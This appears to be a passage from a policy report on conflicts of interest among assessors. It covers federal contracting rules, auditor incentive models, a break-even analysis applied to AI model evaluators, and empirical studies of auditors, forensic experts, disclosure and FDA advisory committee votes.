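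The merger talks stopped in November 2008, a month before the joint venture sent the Army its draft requirements, and resumed in May 2009, after the requirements were final. In July, four HSMM consultants joined the 34-member board reviewing the bids. An AECOM executive who attended the meetings learned that the talks had resumed and told the Army about a potential conflict, but did not say which bid it affected because the talks were confidential. He was the only AECOM employee there who knew of the possible merger, so he offered to withdraw, and the Army accepted this as sufficient. Turner won the $333 million contract in September, and AECOM completed the merger a month later. The HSMM consultants had therefore helped judge a bid involving a company that was about to become their affiliate.

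After two losing bidders protested, the contracting officer collected 42 declarations, interviewed the HSMM consultants and concluded in a 150-page report that there had been no conflict before the award. GAO was not persuaded. It found no specific measures to stop AECOM staff outside the hospital team from reading the team's emails, and no clear process for deciding who could know about the merger talks. It also criticised the officer for being too little involved in designing and monitoring the safeguards. GAO recommended a new competition without Turner, and the Army cancelled Turner's contract.

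The Court of Federal Claims gave the contract back to Turner, and the appeals court agreed. GAO had shown only that unnamed employees might have seen unidentified information. The officer had identified the information AECOM could have accessed and found that it had no competitive use and that every bidder had received it. She had also compared the dates of the merger talks with the dates of changes to the requirements, and checked which employees could have known about the merger. The court confirmed that hard facts showing a potential conflict can be enough, even without an actual one. But a protester cannot establish unequal access just by showing that a company had weak internal barriers.

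The courts considered what the consultants knew when they upheld the officer's report. The SEC's judge was less willing to excuse the PeopleSoft auditor's ignorance. The Federal Circuit's approach makes sense if the concern is bias, since the consultants could not favour a future affiliate they did not know about. A weakness is that the officer did most of her investigation after the award, when finding a serious conflict would have disrupted a $333 million contract.

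GAO's two *Alion Science & Technology* decisions (2006) involved a more direct conflict. ITT had won a contract to advise the Defense Department on using the radio spectrum, but it also made equipment that depended on it. GAO sustained the first protest because the agency had not properly examined the conflict. After the agency reconsidered, GAO accepted a plan under which a subcontractor walled off from ITT would do the conflicted work. This is better than a barrier inside ITT because the subcontractor does not sell the equipment. But ITT still pays the subcontractor, which may hope for more work.

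GAO has been less willing to overrule agencies since *Axiom* and *Turner*, according to a lawyer quoted in Crowell & Moring's *GAO, Courts Give Agencies More Flexibility in OCI Rulings*. It still overrules them when they ignore important facts. In one case, described in Inside Government Contracts' *GAO Sustains Organizational Conflict of Interest Protest of Veterans Affairs Task Order* (2016), the Department of Veterans Affairs had not adequately considered the related work that the winner, Booz Allen Hamilton, was already doing on the same programme.

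### The unfinished rewrite

In late 2022, Congress passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act. Inside Government Contracts' *The Proposed FAR Rule on OCIs* (2025) explains that the act required the FAR Council, which writes the FAR, to issue definitions, examples and standard contract clauses, but set no new standards itself. The council had proposed new conflict rules in 2011 but withdrawn them ten years later.

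Another proposal, published in the Federal Register in January 2025, would require bidders in affected competitions to disclose all relevant information about any conflict, and contractors to report new conflicts that arise during the work. A contracting officer could disqualify a firm for impaired objectivity only if less restrictive measures would not protect the government. The theoretical possibility of a contractor acting in bad faith would not count as a conflict.

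The proposal would also let an officer accept some risk of impaired objectivity without a formal waiver, if the risk was manageable and the benefits of hiring the firm outweighed it. The officer could not accept an unfair competitive advantage this way. Accepting some risk of impaired objectivity may be reasonable when a firm's advice is a small part of the job and the agency can check it. It is harder to justify when the agency is hiring the firm for its independent judgment, because the agency may be unable to tell whether the advice was biased.

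The council has not put these changes into effect. In 2025 it began a separate rewrite of the whole FAR under an executive order from President Trump. George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from rules towards principles. Most agencies already use parts of the rewrite through class deviations, which are temporary departures from the old text. One of these, the Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9*, covers contractor qualifications, the part that has traditionally contained the conflict rules. The January 2025 proposal would have moved those rules to Part 3, but the rewritten Part 3 omits them, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45*. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* says the council plans to deal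 with them later.

Making the rewrite permanent requires formal rulemaking. The council published the first four of twelve planned proposals in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking To Implement FAR Overhaul*. It was still taking comments on another in October, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul*. *Decoding the FAR Rewrite* reports that the council decided not to replace the FAR's definitions as a whole before the rulemaking, so the older definition of an organisational conflict appears to remain in force.

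That definition already covers potential conflicts. As *Identifying and Mitigating Organizational Conflicts of Interest* quotes it, a firm has a conflict if its objectivity "is or might be otherwise impaired", or if it "has an unfair competitive advantage". The January 2025 proposal would also cover potential competitive advantages, by including a firm that "has or may have" one because of unequal access to information. Under either wording, a possible bias counts as a conflict, but the officer still decides whether it is serious enough to deny the firm the contract.

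## The arguments for and against disqualifying on a possibility

Judges, company auditors and government contractors can all lose work because of ties that may never have influenced them. The general argument for this has four premises:

1. A tie can bias assessors without their noticing, and outsiders can rarely prove that it has.
2. The assessor controls much of the evidence that would reveal the bias.
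3. Other people rely on the result and cannot check it.
4. Replacing the assessor beforehand costs less than investigating afterwards.

If all four are true, an unresolved tie should be enough to disqualify an assessor, even with no sign of bias. But how true they are varies with the kind of assessment.

### Testing the premises

The political scientist Andrew Stark defended the premise about hidden bias before the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (*Evidence*, 2025). Like Thompson, Stark said that because "we can never rummage through an official's mind", the rules have to keep officials out of positions where a private interest could affect their judgment. Stark calls this "prophylactic law", and an official with complete integrity can still break it.

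Like Davis and Justice Kennedy, the psychologists Don Moore and George Loewenstein doubt that people can see their own bias. Allen's *What Conflict of Interest?* quotes their description of self-interest as "automatic, viscerally compelling, and typically unconscious". Comparing many cases can reveal a tendency toward bias even when nobody can prove it in a particular case. The New Republic's *There's More Than One Kind of Conflict of Interest in Medical Research* points to large reviews in which trials funded by drug companies were more likely to report that the drug worked. How far the premise supports disqualification therefore depends on how strong the tendency is for the tie in question.

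The same article shows how an assessor can control the evidence. Analysing a clinical trial involves many statistical decisions, and the published paper reports only a few. In 2000 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a study of the painkiller Vioxx whose authors all had financial ties to the drug's manufacturer. Five years later the journal's editors said the authors had wrongly left out three heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx. The New Republic's remedy is to put trial data online so that anyone can redo the analysis. This would weaken the case for disqualification, although nobody can reanalyse a test the assessor chose not to run.

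Results also differ in whether outsiders can check them. From 1984 the *New England Journal of Medicine* required research papers to disclose their authors' financial ties. In 1990 it barred authors from writing editorials and review articles if they had a financial interest in a company they discussed. *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals* (2015), by former editors Steinbrook, Kassirer and Angell, explains that the rule was stricter because editorials and reviews contain no original data, so readers depend entirely on the author's judgment. A safety certificate issued without the underlying test results is more like an editorial than a research paper.

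*Legal Responses to Conflict of Interest* (2005) compares preventing conflicts of interest with two alternatives. Regulators can review the substance of a decision, but they usually know less than the person who made it. The law can also make people liable for bad decisions, but people intent on a short-term goal tend to underestimate that risk. Removing the conflict in advance avoids both problems. However, this does little harm only if someone else can do the work well, so the best argument against strict rules is that a capable replacement may not be available.

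### Losing the people who know most

In May 2015 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published three essays by the cardiologist Lisa Rosenbaum, who argued that medicine had become too suspicious of researchers with industry ties. Rosenbaum said in IRB Advisor's *The doc who kicked the hornet's nest* that companies want to work with the best researchers, so if advisory panels exclude anyone with ties, "you lose the people who know the most".

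One of Rosenbaum's examples was the 2013 American guidelines that recommended statins, which lower cholesterol, for many more people. Critics said the guidelines would mainly benefit drug companies. According to Policy & Medicine's *Reconnecting the Dots* (2015), 7 of the 15 committee members had current or past industry ties. But those with current ties could not vote on the recommendations, an independent contractor chose the studies, and most statins were already available as generics. The example supports mitigating conflicts more than ignoring them, since the committee kept the experts with current ties but did not let them vote.

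Rosenbaum's critics denied that strict rules exclude much expertise. Kassirer and Angell, who had both edited the journal, said they had "nearly always" found outstanding authors without conflicts. HealthWorks Collective's *Conflict-free panels are possible, necessary* cites a study commissioned by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which found that recruiting qualified, unconflicted doctors for an advisory panel would take about a week. This is good evidence about medicine, which has many specialists, but weaker evidence about a field as small as AI evaluation.

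A panel can also learn from experts with conflicts of interest without letting them decide. In Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025), a researcher reports that speakers with such conflicts were more likely to recommend approving a drug. The researcher still wanted to hear from them, because experts often work with the companies that develop drugs. Separating advice from decisions is harder when one evaluator designs the test, runs it and interprets the result.

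The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested. Rosenbaum accepts that scientists who develop a treatment should usually not be the ones to test it on people, because wanting it to succeed can cloud their judgment. Steinbrook and colleagues accept industry funding for research and genuine consulting on specific projects. Robertson (2015), in *The Empire Strikes Back on Conflicts of Interest (COI) in Medicine*, considers it settled that conflicts can create bias and says the remaining task is to weigh the benefits of regulation against its drawbacks.

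### Friendship, ideology and ambition

Rosenbaum (2015) also objects, in *Understanding Bias*, that conflict rules concentrate on money because it is easy to measure ("we go after only what we can count"), when researchers may also want tenure or have an ideological commitment. An evaluator might want to please a friend at the company, or to become famous for discovering a dangerous model. Excluding everyone with industry ties might also select for people who dislike industry.

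A rule about shareholdings would not prevent an agency from choosing experts for their known views. In 2025 the FDA began convening expert panels on disputed topics, and two scholars quoted in RAPS's *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate* said many of the speakers were "seemingly handpicked" because their views were known in advance.

Still, a rule about money can be worth keeping even though it is incomplete. People can list financial ties and often remove them. Money from one company also tends to push everyone who receives it in the same direction, whereas members of a panel may have opposing ideologies. Stark's *Conflict of Interest in American Public Life* lists balance as a remedy for conflicts, along with recusal, selling the interest and disclosure. Balance works only if whoever chooses the panel wants it, and it cannot help when there is only one assessor.

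### Manufactured appearances and fixed rules

A rule against apparent conflicts is also open to abuse. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Banning the Appearance of a Conflict of Interest* (2015) warns that litigants who dislike their judge could find something in the judge's past and call it an appearance of impropriety. The American Bar Association's model code limits this risk by basing its test on what "reasonable minds" would perceive.

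The reasonable-observer test deals with flimsy accusations but not with real ties that someone creates on purpose, as Justice Marshall suspected the prosecutor had done in *Wheat*. A company that feared a particular evaluator could offer a job to one of the evaluator's staff. A sensible rule would therefore count the offer as a conflict only if the employee entertained it.

Stark thinks public officials' conduct should satisfy even "the most casual observer". But he also thinks the penalties must allow for how vague this standard is. His model is Claudette Bradshaw, a Canadian minister who in 2003 found that she had broken the rules by accepting free travel. She repaid the cost and apologised, and the opposition leader took the matter no further. Disqualification is much more severe than repayment and an apology, so it needs a more precise test than a casual observer's opinion.

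In a 1991 lecture, published as *The Paradoxes of Political Ethics* (2015), Thompson argues that an appearance standard is objective if it condemns circumstances that have tended to lead to corruption in the past, such as accepting free flights. A challenger would then have to point to a recognised kind of tie, which in practice turns much of the standard into a fixed list.

Jeffrey Drazen, the editor who published Rosenbaum's essays, told the Canadian medical journal CMAJ that he preferred to judge conflicts case by case. This lets the decision-maker consider the size of a tie and any safeguards, but the decision-maker may have to get the facts from someone with a stake in the outcome, as PeopleSoft's auditor did when it relied on a partner who wanted the deal approved. A fixed rule avoids that problem but can produce odd results, as the list for federal judges does.

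Stark identifies two conflicting trends in American public life. Fixed rules have replaced inquiries into motive, while the idea of an "interest" has expanded beyond money to include other commitments that might impair judgment. An agency can list shareholdings, but to identify ideological commitments it would have to inquire into people's minds, which fixed rules were meant to avoid. Fixed rules therefore seem best for financial ties and close family relationships, and judgment for the rest. Such rules would also answer some of Chief Justice Roberts's questions in *Caperton*.

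### DeAngelo's model of an auditor's incentives

An assessor's incentives depend partly on who else it works for. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the probability that an auditor will both discover a problem and report it. Discovering the problem depends on skill, and reporting it depends on independence.

A new auditor has to spend money learning about a company, and changing auditors has costs for the company too. The existing auditor can therefore charge more than it costs to continue. Economists call this surplus a quasi-rent. The auditor may be tempted to overlook problems because the client can take the surplus away by hiring another firm. But an auditor caught doing so may lose its other clients too, so the surplus from those clients acts like a deposit that it could forfeit.

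A simplified version of the model shows why an auditor with more clients has less reason to conceal a problem. Suppose an auditor has *n* equally valuable clients and finds a problem at one of them. If it reports the problem, that client leaves and it has *n* − 1 clients. If it conceals the problem, it loses all its clients with probability *p*, the chance of being caught, and otherwise keeps all *n*, so it has (1 − *p*)*n* clients on average. Concealment therefore leaves it with more clients on average if (1 − *p*)*n* is greater than *n* − 1, which simplifies to *p* < 1/*n*.

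An auditor with 100 clients has no financial reason to conceal the problem if the chance of being caught is above 1 in 100. With three clients, that threshold rises to 1 in 3, and with only one, the auditor gains financially by concealing the problem unless it is certain to be caught. In this model, an assessor with very few clients is therefore the most likely to give in. An evaluator that works for three AI developers would be in this position, unless it also had other income, such as grants, that it would lose if caught.

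The model assumes that other clients value honesty. Listed companies have reason to value it, because investors distrust accounts signed by a discredited auditor. But if AI developers wanted lenient evaluators and no regulator or customer insisted on strict ones, a reputation for leniency could attract business.

The model also treats a firm as a single decision-maker. Andersen had many clients to lose when it kept Enron, but an individual partner's career may depend mostly on one client. However, Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite research in which auditors reported more conservatively when a client was large relative to their local office. This suggests that concern for reputation can outweigh the temptation to favor a large client, but an office that belongs to a large firm has more to protect than a small independent evaluator.

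### A break-even calculation

A regulator choosing between a skilled assessor with a potential conflict and a less skilled one without has to compare the risk that the first will hide a flaw with the risk that the second will miss it. In an invented example, an AI model has a 5% chance of a dangerous flaw, which would cause $1 billion of harm if nobody caught it. The skilled assessor finds 80% of such flaws but hopes for a job at the developer. If that hope biases the assessor, they report only half of the flaws they otherwise would. The less skilled assessor finds 70%.

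If the skilled assessor is biased, the chance of hiding a real flaw is 2% (5% × 80% × 50%), which gives an expected cost of $20 million (2% × $1 billion). If there is a 10% chance that the assessor is biased, the expected cost of the conflict is $2 million. The replacement misses an extra 10% of flaws, at an expected cost of $5 million (5% × 10% × $1 billion), so the regulator should keep the conflicted assessor. The two options are equally good when the chance of bias is 25%, and above that the regulator should choose the replacement.

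The break-even point moves if the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Break-even chance of bias |
|---|---|
| No change | 25% |
| The replacement finds 60% of flaws | 50% |
| The replacement finds 80% of flaws | 0% |
| Mitigation halves the share of flaws that a biased assessor hides | 50% |
| The same mitigation costs $1 million | 40% |

If an equally skilled replacement is available at no extra cost, any chance of bias is reason enough to switch. Much of the argument between Rosenbaum and the former editors is therefore about how large the gap in skill is.

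The amount of harm multiplies both risks equally, so it does not affect the break-even point unless mitigation or replacement has a cost of its own. High stakes alone are therefore not a reason to prefer the unconflicted assessor, though they do justify spending more on checks. However, a developer has the most to lose from an honest report when its model is dangerous, so the regulator should estimate the chance of bias under that pressure, which may be much higher than in a routine assessment.

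The regulator could also keep the conflicted assessor and hire the replacement as well, so that a flaw is caught if either reports it. If their mistakes are independent, the expected cost of missed flaws is $3 million when the first assessor is unbiased and $9 million when that assessor is biased. Both figures are lower than the $15 million expected from the replacement alone, so the pair is the better choice however likely bias is, before counting the second fee.

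But a regulator that can afford two assessors could also hire two unconflicted ones. If both were as skilled as the replacement, the break-even point would return to 25%. The second assessor would still make a wrong choice less expensive. At a 40% chance of bias, keeping the conflicted assessor costs $3 million more than using the replacement when each works alone, but only $0.9 million more when each has a second assessor. A second assessor helps less if they rely on the first one's tests or also want a job at the developer.

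### Public trust and the burden of proof

The calculation counts only missed dangers, so a conflict that never changes a result adds nothing to the total. Thompson, however, says in his lecture that officials who appear to do wrong actually do wrong, because they undermine public confidence and make it harder for citizens to hold them to account. Anyone who accepts this should count that harm against keeping the conflicted assessor, even if the chance of bias is tiny.

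Rosenbaum also worries about trust but draws a different conclusion. If patients hear that doctors recommend statins for money, they may refuse a drug that would help them. An accusation of conflict can therefore damage deserved trust. People can also trust an assessor with no ties more than its skill justifies. Public trust is worth protecting for its own sake, but mainly when people have good reasons for it.

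Someone also has to estimate the chance of bias, and the evidence will rarely show whether it is 10% or 40%, so the decision will often depend on who has the burden of proof. Mad in America's *Critical responses mount as influential medical journal downplays conflicts of interest* (2015) reports a complaint that the journal's essays assumed collaboration with industry was beneficial while demanding rigorous proof from anyone who wanted to restrict it.

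It seems fairest to put the burden of proving each point on whoever has the information about it. A challenger should have to show that the tie exists. The assessor, who knows what the tie is worth and what has been done about it, should then have to show that it is minor or resolved. If a regulator wants to keep a conflicted assessor because nobody else is good enough, it should have to show that it looked for an alternative.

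## What experiments and records show about conflicted assessors

A regulator deciding whether to replace a conflicted assessor needs to know how much such conflicts change results. Some researchers run experiments in which they randomly give assessors a conflict of interest or remove one. Others study records of past audits, ratings and votes. These records cover real decisions by professionals, but people with ties to a company may also differ from their colleagues in expertise or outlook, which could affect their decisions too.

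### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The most informative experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They assigned each of these factories an auditor and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

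Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that only 41% did. Across all pollutants, the engineers found that about 44% of readings were over the limit. The auditors wrongly reported 29% of all readings as under it, hiding roughly two-thirds of the violations. The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%, leaving roughly one violation in seven hidden.

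About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories with the new arrangement than in the comparison group. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped.

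Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. False reporting had been widespread even though Gujarat already had several of the usual safeguards, including a ban on auditing the same factory more than three years in a row and the threat of losing one's licence.

Because the changes were tested as a package, Duflo and colleagues could not measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped just when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The fee probably mattered too. Factories that chose their own auditors paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably never took all the readings. The Gujarat experiment is therefore better evidence about outright fabrication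 than about subtle bias in honest professionals.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, examined nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in supplier factories, all by one auditing company. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit, and when one of them had visited the factory before. Money and familiarity may have made the auditors lenient, but suppliers that pay for audits may also run better factories, and a factory may have fixed its problems since the last visit. Less experienced and less trained teams also found fewer violations. This supports Rosenbaum's worry about losing expertise, because replacing a conflicted auditor with a novice could leave just as many violations unreported.

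Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

### Taking a side

Feeling that they belong to one side can also bias assessors. Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders for risk, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. The gap was wider on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which requires much judgment, than on a scoring tool based mostly on facts such as age and past convictions, as Thompson's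 emphasis on discretion would lead one to expect.

The experts were assigned to sides at random, so their earlier views cannot explain the gap, though they might in real cases. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* reports a survey of 206 forensic psychologists, in which stronger opponents of the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence in capital cases. A company that can choose its assessor can therefore get a favourable one without pressuring them, and a rule about financial ties would not cover this.

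Experts tend to underestimate their own bias. According to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, forensic evaluators see more bias in their colleagues than in themselves, and they recommend willpower and introspection as remedies.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people with a conflict of interest know that they are distorting their assessments. It compared the public statements of people affiliated with an interested party to their private judgments, which they had a clear incentive to make objective. The affiliation influenced both, which suggests that people believed their own biased assessments. If so, penalties for lying will not remove the bias. However, Gujarat's auditors responded quickly to new incentives, so penalties and bonuses can still reduce deliberate misreporting.

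### Telling people about the conflict

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. One person saw each jar briefly from a distance and guessed its value after receiving a suggestion from an adviser who had a closer look. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. The jars held about $18 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. The people guessing did not discount the advice enough to offset the higher suggestions, so disclosure left them worse off.

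Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict. Advisers may feel that the warning gives them moral permission, or they may be trying to offset the discount they expect. The same researchers found evidence for both in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). In one of its experiments, which used house prices, advisers again inflated their advice more after disclosure, and the people they advised again discounted it too little.

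Disclosure has had better results in other experiments. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that it works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. They think it is much less useful in medicine. But the coin experiments were also unrealistic, because their advisers were volunteers with no licence or professional reputation to lose.

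*Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2020) added reputation to a coin-jar experiment. It found that disclosure can still make advice worse, and that disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. The second finding applies only when the people relying on the advice choose the adviser. In Gujarat, auditors competed for the factories' business, and that competition rewarded leniency.

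Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted conflicted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased if someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, or if people could decide in private or change their minds later. A regulator reading a certifier's declaration would feel less of this pressure than a patient sitting opposite a doctor.

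In the coin-jar experiments, advisers could not avoid their conflicts. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers avoid conflicts and found that many did so when they would otherwise have to disclose them. Disclosure may therefore be most useful before an assessment begins, while the assessor can still sell shares or turn down a consulting job.

### Consulting fees

US companies began publishing their auditors' fees in 2001, which let researchers test the concern, later made famous by Enron, that consulting work makes auditors more lenient. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) examined about 3,000 company filings from the first half of 2001. Companies that paid their auditors relatively more for non-audit services were more likely to match analysts' profit forecasts or beat them slightly.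 They also had larger discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates and that a company's ordinary business does not explain. Both can be signs that managers have adjusted the figures and the auditor has let them.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied whether auditors of financially distressed companies had issued going-concern opinions, which are public warnings that a company might not survive the next year. They found no link between these warnings and either consulting fees or audit fees. Their explanation was that auditors feared lawsuits and a damaged reputation more than losing a client. The market restrains auditors in the same way in DeAngelo's model.

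Auditors may give in on a debatable estimate but refuse to hide a looming bankruptcy, so both results could be right. But accruals are a poor measure of an auditor's leniency because they also vary with a company's growth and profits. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) adjusted accruals for company performance and found no consistent evidence that consulting had compromised auditors.

Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) used a more direct measure, whether a company later had to correct its published accounts. They found no consistent link between corrections and the fees companies paid their auditors for designing financial systems or for internal auditing, services that Congress had barred auditors from selling to their audit clients in 2002. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors had fewer corrections, possibly because the auditors learned more about the company from the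 tax work.

Every auditor in these studies already depended on the client for the audit fee, so the studies measure only the additional effect of consulting. They suggest that this effect was smaller than people assumed after Enron, but they do not show that the bans were mistaken.

### The prospect of a job

Studies of credit analysts come closest to the case of the offshore inspector. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, followed analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated, and compared their ratings with another agency's ratings of the same companies. Before leaving, the analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers but not of other companies, so general leniency does not explain the inflation. Market measures of credit quality suggested that the inflated ratings had also become less informative, which is evidence against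 the explanation that the analysts sincerely believed in the prospects of the companies they joined.

Kempf (2020), in *The Job Rating Game*, studied Moody's analysts who rated securities backed by pools of loans. Investment banks that sold such securities often hired these analysts and tended to pick the more accurate ones. Analysts also became more accurate when banks were hiring more of them. The hope of a job at a bank seems to have encouraged analysts in this market to rate more accurately.

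The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on how specific the analyst's hope of a job is. An analyst who would like to work for some bank someday benefits from a reputation for skill, while one who has a particular employer in mind benefits from pleasing it. This would justify treating job talks much more severely than a general interest in moving to industry. However, Kempf measured accuracy relative to other analysts, so her method could miss leniency that they all shared. The argument also assumes that employers want to hire accurate assessors. An AI developer looking for safety researchers might well hire its toughest evaluator, but a company that wanted easy certificates would not.

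### Sponsored drug trials

A Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues (2017), *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to draw a favourable conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often. Standard measures of research quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, did not explain the difference.

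Companies may sponsor the products most likely to succeed, which would explain some of the gap. But a sponsor can also compare its product with a weak competitor or leave a disappointing trial unpublished, and a reviewer who checks only the published methods will miss both. An outside assessor faces a similar risk if the company decides which tests to run and which results to release.

Another Cochrane team, Nejstgaard and colleagues (2020), looked at people who interpret evidence in documents such as guidelines, editorials and advisory committee reports. Across all the document types, people with financial conflicts were 26% more likely to favour the product. For committee reports alone, the figure was 20%, with a margin of error that just included no effect.

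### Removing conflicted members from drug committees

The FDA asks committees of outside experts to vote on whether it should approve certain drugs. Members report their financial interests in advance. The agency may then exclude a conflicted member from a meeting, or grant a waiver if it needs the member's expertise. Since the votes are public, researchers can recount them without the conflicted members and see whether disqualification would have changed the result.

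*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 FDA advisory committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73% of them, but the FDA excluded members only about 1% of the time. At 76 meetings, the committee voted yes or no on a question about a specific product. Excluding everyone with a conflict would not have reversed any of these votes.

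Excluding committee members with conflicts would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8. Much of this difference may reflect arithmetic rather than bias. If a committee votes 12 to 0 for a drug and three members have conflicts, removing them cuts the margin from 12 to 9 even though they voted the same way as everyone else.

A better test compares members within the same meeting. At the 23 meetings where this was possible, members with any conflict were 10% more likely to vote for the drug. The effect was clearest among members with ties to competitors, who were 20% more likely to support the drug, although their financial interest would seem to favour rejecting it. Ties to the drug's own maker showed no clear effect, but only 11 meetings could be used. Lurie and colleagues suggest that any industry tie may indicate a generally favourable attitude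 to drug companies. If so, selling the shares or ending the contract would not remove the bias.

*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members who had no financial ties, the odds of voting in the sponsor's favor were 1.49 times as high for members with ties only to the drug's sponsor, and 4.97 times as high for those who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from members with no ties.

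If a member without ties has a 60% chance of voting for the sponsor, an exclusive tie would raise this to about 69%, and an exclusive advisory board seat to about 88%. The same researcher, now Genevieve Kanter, gave a similar estimate at a conference reported by AJMC, putting the effect of a sponsor tie at about 10 percentage points. Experts who work for several companies may depend less on each one, as in DeAngelo's model. But a company presumably invites people onto its advisory board because they already think well of its products, so the seat may reflect a favourable opinion more than it creates one.

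The Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013) analysed 5,719 votes on 416 drugs between 1997 and 2012. Experts with conflicts voted for approval 64.2% of the time and experts without them 62.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Removing everyone with a conflict would have changed five committee results, two against the drug and three in its favour.

The people who study these conflicts have ties of their own. The institute's board of overseers, which reviews its work, included lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline. The 2006 study came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had earlier threatened to sue the FDA for disclosing too little about its advisers' finances. Each group reached the conclusion one might have predicted, but both found that removing conflicted members would rarely have changed a result. Anyone can check that finding by recounting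 the votes.

| Study | Period | Link between conflicts and votes | Results changed by removing conflicted members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | 2001–2004 | Weak, and mainly for ties to competitors | 0 of 76 meetings |
| Pham-Kanter | 1997–2011 | Clear for exclusive ties to the sponsor | Not part of the main findings |
| Searle Civil Justice Institute | 1997–2012 | None for experts | 5, across 416 drugs |

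At least one vote was an exception. In 2005 a committee considered three painkillers of the same class as Vioxx. Members who had received consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour, compared with 56% for the other members. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Lurie and colleagues describe this case but did not count it, because it fell outside their study period and the FDA had not classed it as a meeting about a specific product. Even if most votes are not close, a conflict can matter a great deal in those that are.

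Recounting the votes without the conflicted members also assumes that they did not influence anyone else, an assumption the US Supreme Court rejected for judges in *Williams*. Lurie and colleagues looked for such influence and found no link between the share of conflicted members at a meeting and how the committee voted, though their sample was small.

A more serious problem is that the FDA had already excluded some members before anyone voted. Lurie said in *Testimony of Peter Lurie, MD, MPH* (2024) that the agency appears to exclude more people for conflicts than it grants waivers to, and that the excluded people's conflicts may well be worse. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) reports that for 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids, the FDA excluded members 15 times and granted one financial waiver. The weak effects in these studies therefore come from committees from which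 the FDA had already excluded some people, and we can't infer from them what would happen if it stopped.

Recounting also leaves the conflicted member's seat empty, when in practice the agency would try to fill it. In 2007 Congress restricted waivers so tightly that the FDA could seldom use conflicted experts. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found that the average expertise of committee members then fell sharply and that members became more likely to vote for approval, the opposite of what supporters of the restriction expected. This is the nearest thing to a real trial of disqualification, but it compares one period with another, so a change in the drugs under review could also have affected the votes.

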